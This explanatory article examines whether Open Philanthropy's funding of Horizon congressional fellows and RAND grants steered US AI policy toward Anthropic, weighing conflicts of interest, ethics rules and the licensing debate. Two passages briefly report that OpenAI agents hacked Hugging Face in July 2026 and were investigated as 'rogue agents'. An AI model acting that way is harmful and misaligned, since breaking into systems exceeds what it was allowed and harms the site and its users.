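# The charge that Open Philanthropy's AI policy fellows and think-tank grants served Anthropic

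## Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic and what critics infer from them

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Most of its grants draw on Good Ventures, the foundation they started in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in 2017 (Coacci, 2025, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*). By September 2026 it had given away about $7 billion, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Large shares of that money go to global health and to work on the dangers of AI.

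Many of Anthropic's early staff sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that began at Oxford and tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its model of a good donation was buying mosquito nets. Many of its members later concluded that advanced AI could end human life, and that preventing this matters more than most other causes.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has roots in the same circles. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

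The controversy dates from October 2023, with Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and that it had financial and personal links to leading AI companies. Reporters, researchers and US senators have since charged that such staff and grants steered American AI rules in Anthropic's favour. Open Philanthropy, its grantees and their defenders deny this.

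### The money and the people

Moskovitz was one of the investors who together put $124 million into Anthropic in 2021. He also attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer.

In October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Bordelon that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. That addresses only part of the concern, because a director owes duties to the company even if he owns none of it, and Muehlhauser also worked on grants for AI policy. He left the board in 2024. Anthropic's notice, *Jay Kreps appointed to board of directors*, gives his reason as a wish to focus on Open Philanthropy. Plushcap's *Jay Kreps appointed to board of directors* (2024), a catalogue entry, dates the notice to 29 May.

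Holden Karnofsky's position was even more awkward. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, served as its chief executive, and was its director of AI strategy when the controversy began. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and one of its founders. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, is Karnofsky's former roommate, and the couple lived with him while they were engaged. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025. He went to work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's protocol for managing the risks of powerful models.

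The household's interest is now very large. The seven founders hold nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values at $112 billion at the price of the November 2026 share offering. These figures imply that each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion, of which about $4 billion would remain after the gift. While Karnofsky directed AI strategy at the funder, his wife part-owned a company that AI policy would regulate. This is a conflict of interest by any ordinary definition, whether or not he acted on it. Bordelon reported the marriage but did not report any grant that Karnofsky made or shaped for Anthropic's benefit. Karnofsky took his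 job at Anthropic more than a year after the events of 2023.

Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI are older than its links to Anthropic. In 2016 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz founded. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021. Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, was a director of both Asana and OpenAI.

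These links to OpenAI weaken the charge that the fellows and think tanks served Anthropic in particular. If old friendships and old money predicted whom they would help, they were as likely in 2023 to help OpenAI, which was richer, as Anthropic. A rule that suited every well-funded laboratory would protect Anthropic from start-ups but not from OpenAI. The one real difference was that Moskovitz stood to gain from Anthropic's growth in a way that he did not from OpenAI's, since Levine described the $30 million for OpenAI as support for safety work and "not an equity investment". Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organisation became more of a business.

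### Three charges and four links

Critics have made at least three complaints about these ties, often together, but evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

Some critics argue that the policies Open Philanthropy's grantees promoted would entrench Anthropic and a few other leading firms. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument about government licences for advanced AI. She expected that only a handful of companies would be able to obtain them.

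Raji's larger complaint was that speculative harms drew attention away from existing ones. She told Bordelon that the concern with them was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we’re experiencing". AI systems already inject bias, spread misinformation and weaken privacy and copyright, and she thought that lawmakers who overlooked these problems would write the wrong rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the talk of cataclysm "speculative science fiction". He also argued that Congress has so little patience for technology that reformers may get "one shot", which they could use up on extinction instead of discrimination.

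The best evidence for diversion comes from Representative Ted Lieu, who said in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from the end of 2023, that very few of the people who came to him about AI asked for rules on biased facial recognition. Lieu was describing visitors to one office, and nobody quoted in the article claims to know whether Congress would have legislated on bias if the others had not come.

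Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that it was a mistake to treat a focus on catastrophic risks as "a dismissal of all other research". He said critics had also called the group's work on pandemics speculative until COVID came. Data on catastrophes are scarce because the catastrophes have not happened yet, and he thought the stakes too high to wait until they do. He granted that experts disagreed. Later events have helped his case. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Berger told Smith that his colleagues had predicted this sort of thing many years earlier. His reply addresses people who think the danger is imaginary, but it does not answer Venkatasubramanian's point about attention, because even a serious risk can crowd out another. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation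 and an ally of the movement, said that Washington could deal with both kinds of risk at once. But he then called the question of racial bias in face recognition a "major distraction", which seems to concede that attention is scarce.

If the fellows and grants diverted attention from the present faults of AI systems, that would be a harm even if Moskovitz had never owned a share in Anthropic. It would also have helped Google, Meta and every other company that sells systems with those faults, so it is weak evidence of a favour to Anthropic.

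The remaining complaint concerns conflict of interest and disclosure. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws from which their backers could conceivably gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy staff through an ostensibly independent foundation. This complaint does not depend on proof of bad motives or even of influence. It is weakest where it calls the ties "undisclosed", because Bordelon took much of his material from the public web pages of Open Philanthropy and of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that places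 the fellows. It is unclear, however, how much the lawmakers and their constituents knew about the ties.

The charge that gives the controversy its name is the commercial one, and it is the most demanding. It needs four things to be true together:

1. The funder, or someone who directs it, stood to gain if Anthropic prospered.
2. The funder could influence what the staff it paid for wrote or advised.
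3. Those staff changed a law, an order or a rule.
4. The change favoured Anthropic.

The shareholding and the marriage support only the first link. Critics have to argue the others separately for the fellows in Congress, the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The second link is hard to assess because a funder may have influence without ever giving an instruction. Schreckinger (2023) put this to Bordelon in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Bordelon said that Open Philanthropy's grants often came with few conditions beyond a choice of topic. In his view, the amount of money made policy experts who doubted the extinction argument reluctant to say so on the record, and think tanks began to sound alike. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, gave a more specific account in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. She said that while she was at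 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors pressed researchers to present issues as catastrophic in order to win further grants from Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for the centre answered that its work on large biological threats began long before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016. Even if Connell is right, she describes pressure towards a subject, and it would take further steps to show that this benefited Anthropic.

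### Motive

Those accused have mostly responded by defending their motives. Moskovitz told Bordelon in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work", and that he had invested for the same reason he donated, to make the arrival of powerful AI safer. Levine said it was "misguided" to suppose that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees acted for money.

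The strongest support for their side may come from Bordelon, the reporter whose work started the controversy. When Schreckinger asked him whether the campaign was altruism or ordinary industry lobbying in a new form, he answered, "I don’t think it’s an either/or." He said that even critics believed most of these people were "true believers" about existential risk. He also reported a less charitable explanation, that technology companies benefit from talk of the end of civilisation because it distracts lawmakers from privacy, bias and copyright.

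The staff's sincerity settles less than either side tends to assume. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, said that many in the movement believe "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer", and so are not eager to reduce concentration in the industry. Someone who sincerely holds that view might support a rule that enriched Anthropic without thinking about anyone's shares. Sincerity is therefore a good defence against an accusation of corruption, but it doesn't answer the fourth link, which concerns only the policy's effect.

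### Where the shares went

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. Coacci put the stake at $500 million and described the nonprofit as a vehicle for reinvesting the returns. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report of 19 November 2026 in which Levine, now speaking for the couple, said they did not want to profit personally from selling the stock. He declined to name the nonprofit.

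Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq that same day. It raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and its market value was $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, according to Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The Times reported only that the transferred stake was worth "billions of dollars." A funding round valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025. If the $500 million figure dates from about then, and the nonprofit has sold nothing, its stake would be worth at most $12.5 billion at the offering price. The real figure should be lower because Anthropic has issued new shares since.

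If the arrangement is as Levine describes it, the transfer prevents Moskovitz and Tuna from enriching themselves by helping Anthropic. But they had already promised the gains to charity in 2023, and the transfer does not remove the likelier temptation for committed philanthropists, which is to have more to give. A nonprofit whose assets rise with Anthropic's share price has a reason to want the price to rise, and so does any organisation that hopes for its grants. If the unnamed nonprofit funds AI policy work, the conflict has moved to its grantees, whereas if it buys malaria nets, the conflict over AI rules has largely gone. Outsiders cannot tell which it does, and naming it would partly answer them. The transfer has no bearing on the events of 2022 and 2023, when Moskovitz still held the shares himself.

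His conduct counts against the idea that the shares govern his opinions. He told the Times, for its report on the day of the listing, that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." An investor who cared mainly about the share price would not have said that on that day.

### Money that has not yet arrived

Moskovitz's stake may soon matter less than the fortunes of Anthropic's founders and staff. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely main channel for their donations. Berger told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said the organisation lacked the personal stakes others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said he had "basically no idea" how much the new donors would give. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares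 until spring 2027. Any influence this money has today therefore comes from the expectation of future donations.

Some effective altruists also worry about that influence. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes a commenter on the movement's online forum who predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The same commenter warned that groups which took the money might come to look like a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. Transformer discloses that its own primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which shows how hard it is to find an observer outside the network. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has raised a similar problem. Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and he noted that its employees could become a major source of donations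 for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

Some of those nonprofits have taken precautions. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and says it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI laboratories. The Center for AI Safety has published no policy on gifts from employees of those laboratories.

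TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* extends the worry to future funding. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is funded by philanthropy, including a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That money came from Facebook shares. If the next round comes from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, a fall in their value would cut the budget for examining those companies when examination was most needed. This is a sound argument about incentives, but Redwood investigated OpenAI, so its inquiry cannot show how a grantee would treat Anthropic.

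Actual cases of favouritism are harder to find than reasons to expect them. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a grantmaker that thought her approach unlikely to work would also have refused. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped to create it. That split is hard to reconcile with the claim that the prospect of donations has silenced the movement.

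### The broader charge of 2026

In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that sides with the Trump administration against Anthropic, took up the accusation. In the executive summary of the group's paper *The $43 Billion Machine*, Bull Moose president Aiden Buzzetti describes a network of effective altruist donors and "the people behind Anthropic" that funds left-of-centre causes and a regulatory agenda aimed at the administration. He puts the network's political giving at more than $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats, and Moskovitz's share at $135 million, all to Democrats.

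Buzzetti reaches the $43 billion in his title by adding $5.9 billion already spent to $37.8 billion promised. Transformer calculated the second figure from the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, using Anthropic's valuation of February 2026. Nearly nine-tenths of the "machine" is therefore money that the founders had not yet donated or assigned to recipients. The part already spent includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which also funds bed nets and animal welfare. The donation figures, if correct, show that these donors prefer Democrats, but not that any of them bought a rule for Anthropic. Buzzetti's own account of the company's standing in Washington suggests the opposite, since he writes that President Trump barred it from federal agencies and that the Pentagon's chief labelled it a supply-chain risk. His case is stronger in the states, where he says the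 network is promoting copies of SB 53, California's AI law.

*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner that September, made a narrower claim, that allies of the company back organisations that warn the public about AI. Readers of such warnings have good reason to want to know who paid for them. But such a tie supports at most the first of the four links, and people who took the warnings seriously might well want less of what Anthropic sells.

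Buzzetti also lists Senate offices and federal departments where fellowships funded by Coefficient Giving have placed people. The charge that these fellows served Anthropic's commercial interests depends on what they did in those jobs, which a list of placements doesn't show.

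## Horizon fellows in Congress and the proposal to license AI companies

The Horizon fellowship began as an Open Philanthropy programme. In its first call for applications, Open Philanthropy said it wanted more people working where American policy overlapped with its own "longtermism-motivated work", meaning work intended to protect the distant future. In January 2022 it recommended $2,869,940 for the first class of 15, whom it called "our fellows". Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists grants to individual fellows and to some of their host organisations.

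The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, then took over the programme. Bordelon wrote in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon. But Levine said that Horizon's people had first run the fellowship as consultants, and that even then Open Philanthropy had taken no "active role" in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

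That is hard to reconcile with what applicants read at the time. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the effective altruism forum, the fellowship's organisers wrote that they were "particularly excited to support fellows who share OP's focus" on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. In Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, they described an application form that asked candidates how their interests and plans aligned with the grantmaker's goals. Even if the consultants wrote all of this, they were choosing people in Open Philanthropy's name and with its priorities in mind.

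Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, told Bordelon that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Bordelon contrasted this with a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's later web page omitted this language. Zwetsloot was describing Horizon's practice in 2023, so his answer may well have been true. The earlier documents show a preference for people who cared about the funder's subjects, but they don't show a test of belief or a preference for people who would help Anthropic.

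### What the fellows did

By October 2023, Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, an influential member of the Judiciary Committee, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Bordelon documented these placements well.

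He had less evidence about their work. He wrote that the fellows in Congress seemed to have "direct roles" in drafting AI legislation. His source was a programme page where Open Philanthropy listed "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues" among a congressional fellow's activities. That job description doesn't show that any fellow drafted a particular bill. He also had photographs from inside the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting of senators, technology executives and researchers in September 2023. They showed at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, which is evidence that the fellows had access but of little else.

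Young's spokesperson said the senator's fellow specialised in biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". Heinrich's spokesperson said senior aides always supervised his fellow. An aide at the Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired full-time, had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some provisions on AI research. The House Science Committee's fellow worked under its policy staff. Rounds's office did not reply. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was helping with his plans to license AI companies, but said the senator "makes his own, independent decisions on policy".

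Zwetsloot added that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. This is consistent with the current terms in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), under which fellows decide which hosts to pursue, Horizon pays them, and the host directs their work. A recruitment notice at Rutgers lists salaries of $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, for one or two years. Under such terms, a funder has little say over fellows' daily tasks. It has influence earlier, through the choice of whom to train and pay, and perhaps later, if fellows hope to work for other groups it funds.

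### Who may pay a congressional fellow

Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), the 1970 law on lending staff to federal agencies, lets nonprofits pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government". Lazzaro (2023) repeated this four days later in the Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

It appears to be wrong as applied to Congress. Title 5 of the U.S. Code defines "Federal agency" to cover executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several bodies attached to Congress, including the Library of Congress and the Botanic Garden. The definition does not list the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for the federal workforce, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office has little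 in common with the congressional bodies already listed.

The Act does apply to fellows in executive departments. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, an agency may borrow someone for up to two years, extendable by two more, and may pay all, some or none of the cost. Borrowed staff must obey federal conflict-of-interest law, which bars them from taking part in matters in which they or the organisation they are connected with have a financial interest.

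Each chamber of Congress bans private subsidies for official work but makes an exception for fellowships. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* permits fellowships that mainly serve the fellow's education, but bars a fellow paid primarily by a single company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interest. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* prohibits duties that would bring "any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization".

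Stretton's objection that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest therefore looks more like a fair paraphrase of the existing rules than a call for reform. His group, POGO, had quoted the Senate restriction years earlier in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*.

Whether Horizon's fellows broke the rules depends on who counts as the funder. Horizon has no shares in AI companies, so if it is the funder, its fellows could work on most AI bills. If the funder is Moskovitz, who held Anthropic stock at the time, a bill to regulate AI companies is clearly related to his interest. The Senate's guidance does not settle cases where money passes through an intermediary. The House manual has a more lenient example, in which a drug company's scientist may work for the Science Committee while the company pays her, as long as she avoids legislation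 that would directly benefit it. Bordelon reported no ethics complaint or ruling about a Horizon fellow.

Skaggs had a stronger case on disclosure than his quoted remarks suggest. Senate Rule 41, *Political Fund Activity; Definitions*, requires a supervisor to report who pays an outside-funded fellow and how much. POGO found that about 14% of the 442 reports from Senate fellows between April 2016 and July 2018 omitted the source of the money. The House required no report, and neither chamber required a sponsor to name its own donors. A Senate office that filled in every form correctly would have named Horizon but need not have named Open Philanthropy. Horizon broke no rule, but a constituent who read the form would not have learned what Skaggs thought the public should know.

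### Would licences have favoured Anthropic?

The licensing proposal is the best test of the charge that the fellows served Anthropic's commercial interests, because it was specific and came from an office that had a fellow. In 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a framework for legislation that would have required companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI.

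Raji's argument that only a few companies could cope with such a regime depends on fixed costs. If a licence cost $10 million in testing, lawyers and staff, it would take up 1% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year, but 20% of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million. The large laboratory might dislike the expense but still gain from it if it kept the start-up out of the market.

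Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would impose "unique hurdles and costs" on the richest companies, and he named OpenAI and Anthropic. He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because they build less dangerous systems and need not be subject to the rules. The start-up in the example above would pay nothing. Venkatasubramanian disagreed, and thought any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage.

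Raji's argument holds if the law requires a licence from everyone who builds advanced AI and defines "advanced" broadly. If the law requires one only above a high threshold of computing power or capability, Levine is right about companies that stay below it, but not about those that want to grow. Anthropic was only two years old in 2023, and a newcomer that tried to repeat its rise would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. A fixed threshold would also cover more companies as computing became cheaper.

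The advantage to incumbents also depends on how the government grants licences. If officials must license anyone who passes a published test, the advantage is roughly the cost of the test. If officials can refuse on their own judgement, companies with large legal and policy teams will probably do better. A licence that made developers responsible for later misuse would be hardest on those who release their models for anyone to download, as Meta does, and would favour companies that keep control of their models, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Bordelon describes the framework too briefly to show which kind of licence the senators had in mind.

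A licensing law could have helped Anthropic, but the company was not an obvious supporter of one. Jack Clark, one of its founders, tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition counts against the idea that the fellows were carrying out Anthropic's wishes, though it does not disprove Raji's point about the effect, since a company can profit from a rule that its founder dislikes. Altman, by contrast, had urged Congress to adopt licensing. OpenAI also had $13 billion from Microsoft, while Amazon was expected to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. If Blumenthal's fellow did work on the proposal, OpenAI, the fellow's former employer, had the clearest reason to be pleased.

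There is better public evidence that Open Philanthropy's think-tank grantees promoted licensing than that its fellows did. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose research Open Philanthropy supported with a grant in 2020, later argued for licensing, and a RAND researcher circulated a detailed proposal. The center's spokesperson said the center takes no institutional positions. Bordelon did not report any Horizon fellow in Hawley's office.

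### The industry's lobbyists and the industry's fellows

Licensing quickly lost support, as Bordelon reported in 2024 in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign that included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They presented AI as a business opportunity and argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. In April 2024 he called licences for the most advanced models "the wrong path". Lieu, who had once said he was "freaked out" by such models, now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent.

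Young's shift is more telling because he had hosted a Horizon fellow, and any attempt by the fellows to frighten senators into new laws had not worked on him. He told Politico that people grew more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about the models.

Congress did not adopt the framework. In 2024, ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* quoted lawmakers and lobbyists who credited the industry's campaign with the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that in June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released another draft framework for governing the most advanced models.

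Given this history, the 2023 headline about a network that "took over Washington" looks overstated, at least for Congress. The industry also had far more money. Horizon received $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, or about $10 million a year, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings. Lazzaro put federal lobbying spending by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $69 million in 2022. The comparison is rough, because the companies lobbied on much besides AI and a fellow inside an office may achieve more than a lobbyist outside it. Defeat in Congress is also weak evidence about influence over the executive branch, which can issue orders without a vote.

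Technology companies also helped fund AI fellows in Congress. In October 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to Congress for 50 years, placed six AI specialists in Senate offices. Bordelon reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023) that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had proposed the program to the association's chief executive over dinner in July and then asked friends at the companies to contribute. Heinrich and Rounds each took one of these fellows in addition to their Horizon fellow.

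AAAS defended itself much as Horizon had, by saying that donors had no part in choosing fellows or offices. But the conflict was more direct here, because the companies that would have to obey any new law were helping to pay the staff of senators who might write it. Anthropic was not among the companies AAAS named.

Levine and Zwetsloot had both cited AAAS and TechCongress, another fellowship programme, as evidence that Horizon's model was ordinary. Horizon has given $150,000 to AAAS and $240,000 to TechCongress, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. But TechCongress runs on different principles. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that it no longer takes corporate money and that he is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI. Horizon was set up largely for people with that interest.

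A commenter on the effective altruism forum complained that Bordelon treated industry lobbying "as business as usual but philanthropy as weird and possibly nefarious". The tone of the October 2023 article partly supports this. But seven weeks later Bordelon published his investigation of the AAAS fellows. In it, Stretton made the same objection to corporate money, comparing the scheme to banks paying staff who worked on the Banking Committee. The complaint is a fairer criticism of people who took up the first article and ignored the second.

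Both kinds of fellowship exist partly because Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and pays too little to keep many experts. Zwetsloot said that offices needed their own specialists partly to avoid being "overpowered by corporate lobbying", and that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked Transformer why Congress relies on outside expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Reviving the old office would cost about $100 million a year, by one estimate in the same article. Without similar spending, a ban on outside fellows would probably make members of Congress more dependent on company briefings.

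### Cruz's letters and Horizon since 2024

On 1 July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took the accusation to the executive branch in letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Commerce, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation. He announced the letters in the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. He suspected that privately paid outsiders on loan to agencies had helped carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. Agencies had completed the order's first tasks by April with only 150 new AI staff.

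Cruz's letter to the science foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, cited Bordelon's October 2023 article. Cruz asked for the name, title, office and AI duties of everyone working there under the IPA or a similar programme, with copies of their agreements. He also asked which employees the foundation had hired for, or moved to, AI work since October 2023. The deadline for a response was 15 July.

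These were reasonable questions, because nobody outside the agencies could answer them. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had found in 2022 that OPM did not know how often agencies used the programme, as Axios' *Scoop* noted. Cruz's conclusion that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside went further than his evidence, because his main examples were two rich individuals, Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He said Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the Department of Commerce, but of the three he wrote only to Commerce. He also acknowledged that agencies could have met their deadlines by giving existing staff more work.

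The Washington Examiner's 2025 investigation of Horizon, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, mentions no answer from any of the four agencies and repeats the claim that the IPA covers Congress. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which fits poorly with the idea of a partisan operation. It also reported that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, so, as with Blumenthal two years earlier, the evidence does not show whether the fellow had any influence. An unnamed source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls, and the newspaper noted that some had published essays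 against the apocalyptic view of AI.

Horizon told the newspaper that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that its donors span the political spectrum. In 2023 Zwetsloot had not answered when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings now show that Good Ventures supplied $11.8 million, or 39%, of the $30.1 million that Grantable records for 2022 to 2024. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors whom the public cannot usually identify, so Moskovitz's share could be larger. Horizon says that it accepts no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of donors. It does accept donations from individuals, and a ban on corporate money would not by itself exclude gifts from people who own shares in Anthropic.

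## RAND's grants and its part in President Biden's AI executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which did not need approval from Congress and required companies building the most powerful AI models to report on them to the government. Staff of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that grew out of research for the US Air Force in the 1940s, had helped shape the order. RAND had received large gifts from Open Philanthropy that year, and its president, Jason Matheny, had become a trustee of Anthropic in September. The ties between funder, company and policy are closer here than they were for the Horizon fellows, and there is better evidence of what the staff did.

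### Gifts at Matheny's discretion

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for Matheny to spend as he saw fit. He used it to start a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy explained that Matheny's earlier work in government and at Georgetown had impressed its staff. In October 2023 it awarded RAND another $10.5 million on the same terms. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023), Matheny divided this money among a training programme, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China.

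Muehlhauser recommended both grants, the second while he was an Anthropic director. He is a more direct link between Anthropic and RAND than Moskovitz is, because he picked the grantee.

Bordelon's October 2023 article describes the second gift as $10 million, given in May for the study of biosecurity, which was almost certainly separate from the $10.5 million. Open Philanthropy also lists $14 million to RAND for biosecurity, again at Matheny's discretion, and the $10 million was probably part of it. Politico's total of "more than $15 million" therefore seems to leave out the $10.5 million. If Bordelon's biosecurity figure is right, the 2023 gifts came to about $26 million.

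Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2024) and *RAND Corporation* (2025) give the dates of two later grants to RAND. Open Philanthropy describes one for a RAND policy centre, and Longterm Wiki's *RAND* (2026), a database of grants, records the largest.

| Date | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training; research fund |
| Probably from May 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity |
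| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training; research fund; graduate school; China centre |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training; research fund |
| 2024, probably July | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training; research fund; graduate school; China centre |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

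The total is $56 million, and Open Philanthropy left all of it to Matheny's discretion except, apparently, the money for Canary.

RAND could have survived without these gifts. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* show revenue of $501.7 million in the year to September 2023, so $26 million would have been about 5% of the total. Federal agencies supplied 88% of its income from American contracts and grants. But contributions, which are not payments for client work, rose from $14.8 million to $74.6 million that year, and Open Philanthropy may have supplied as much as a third of them.

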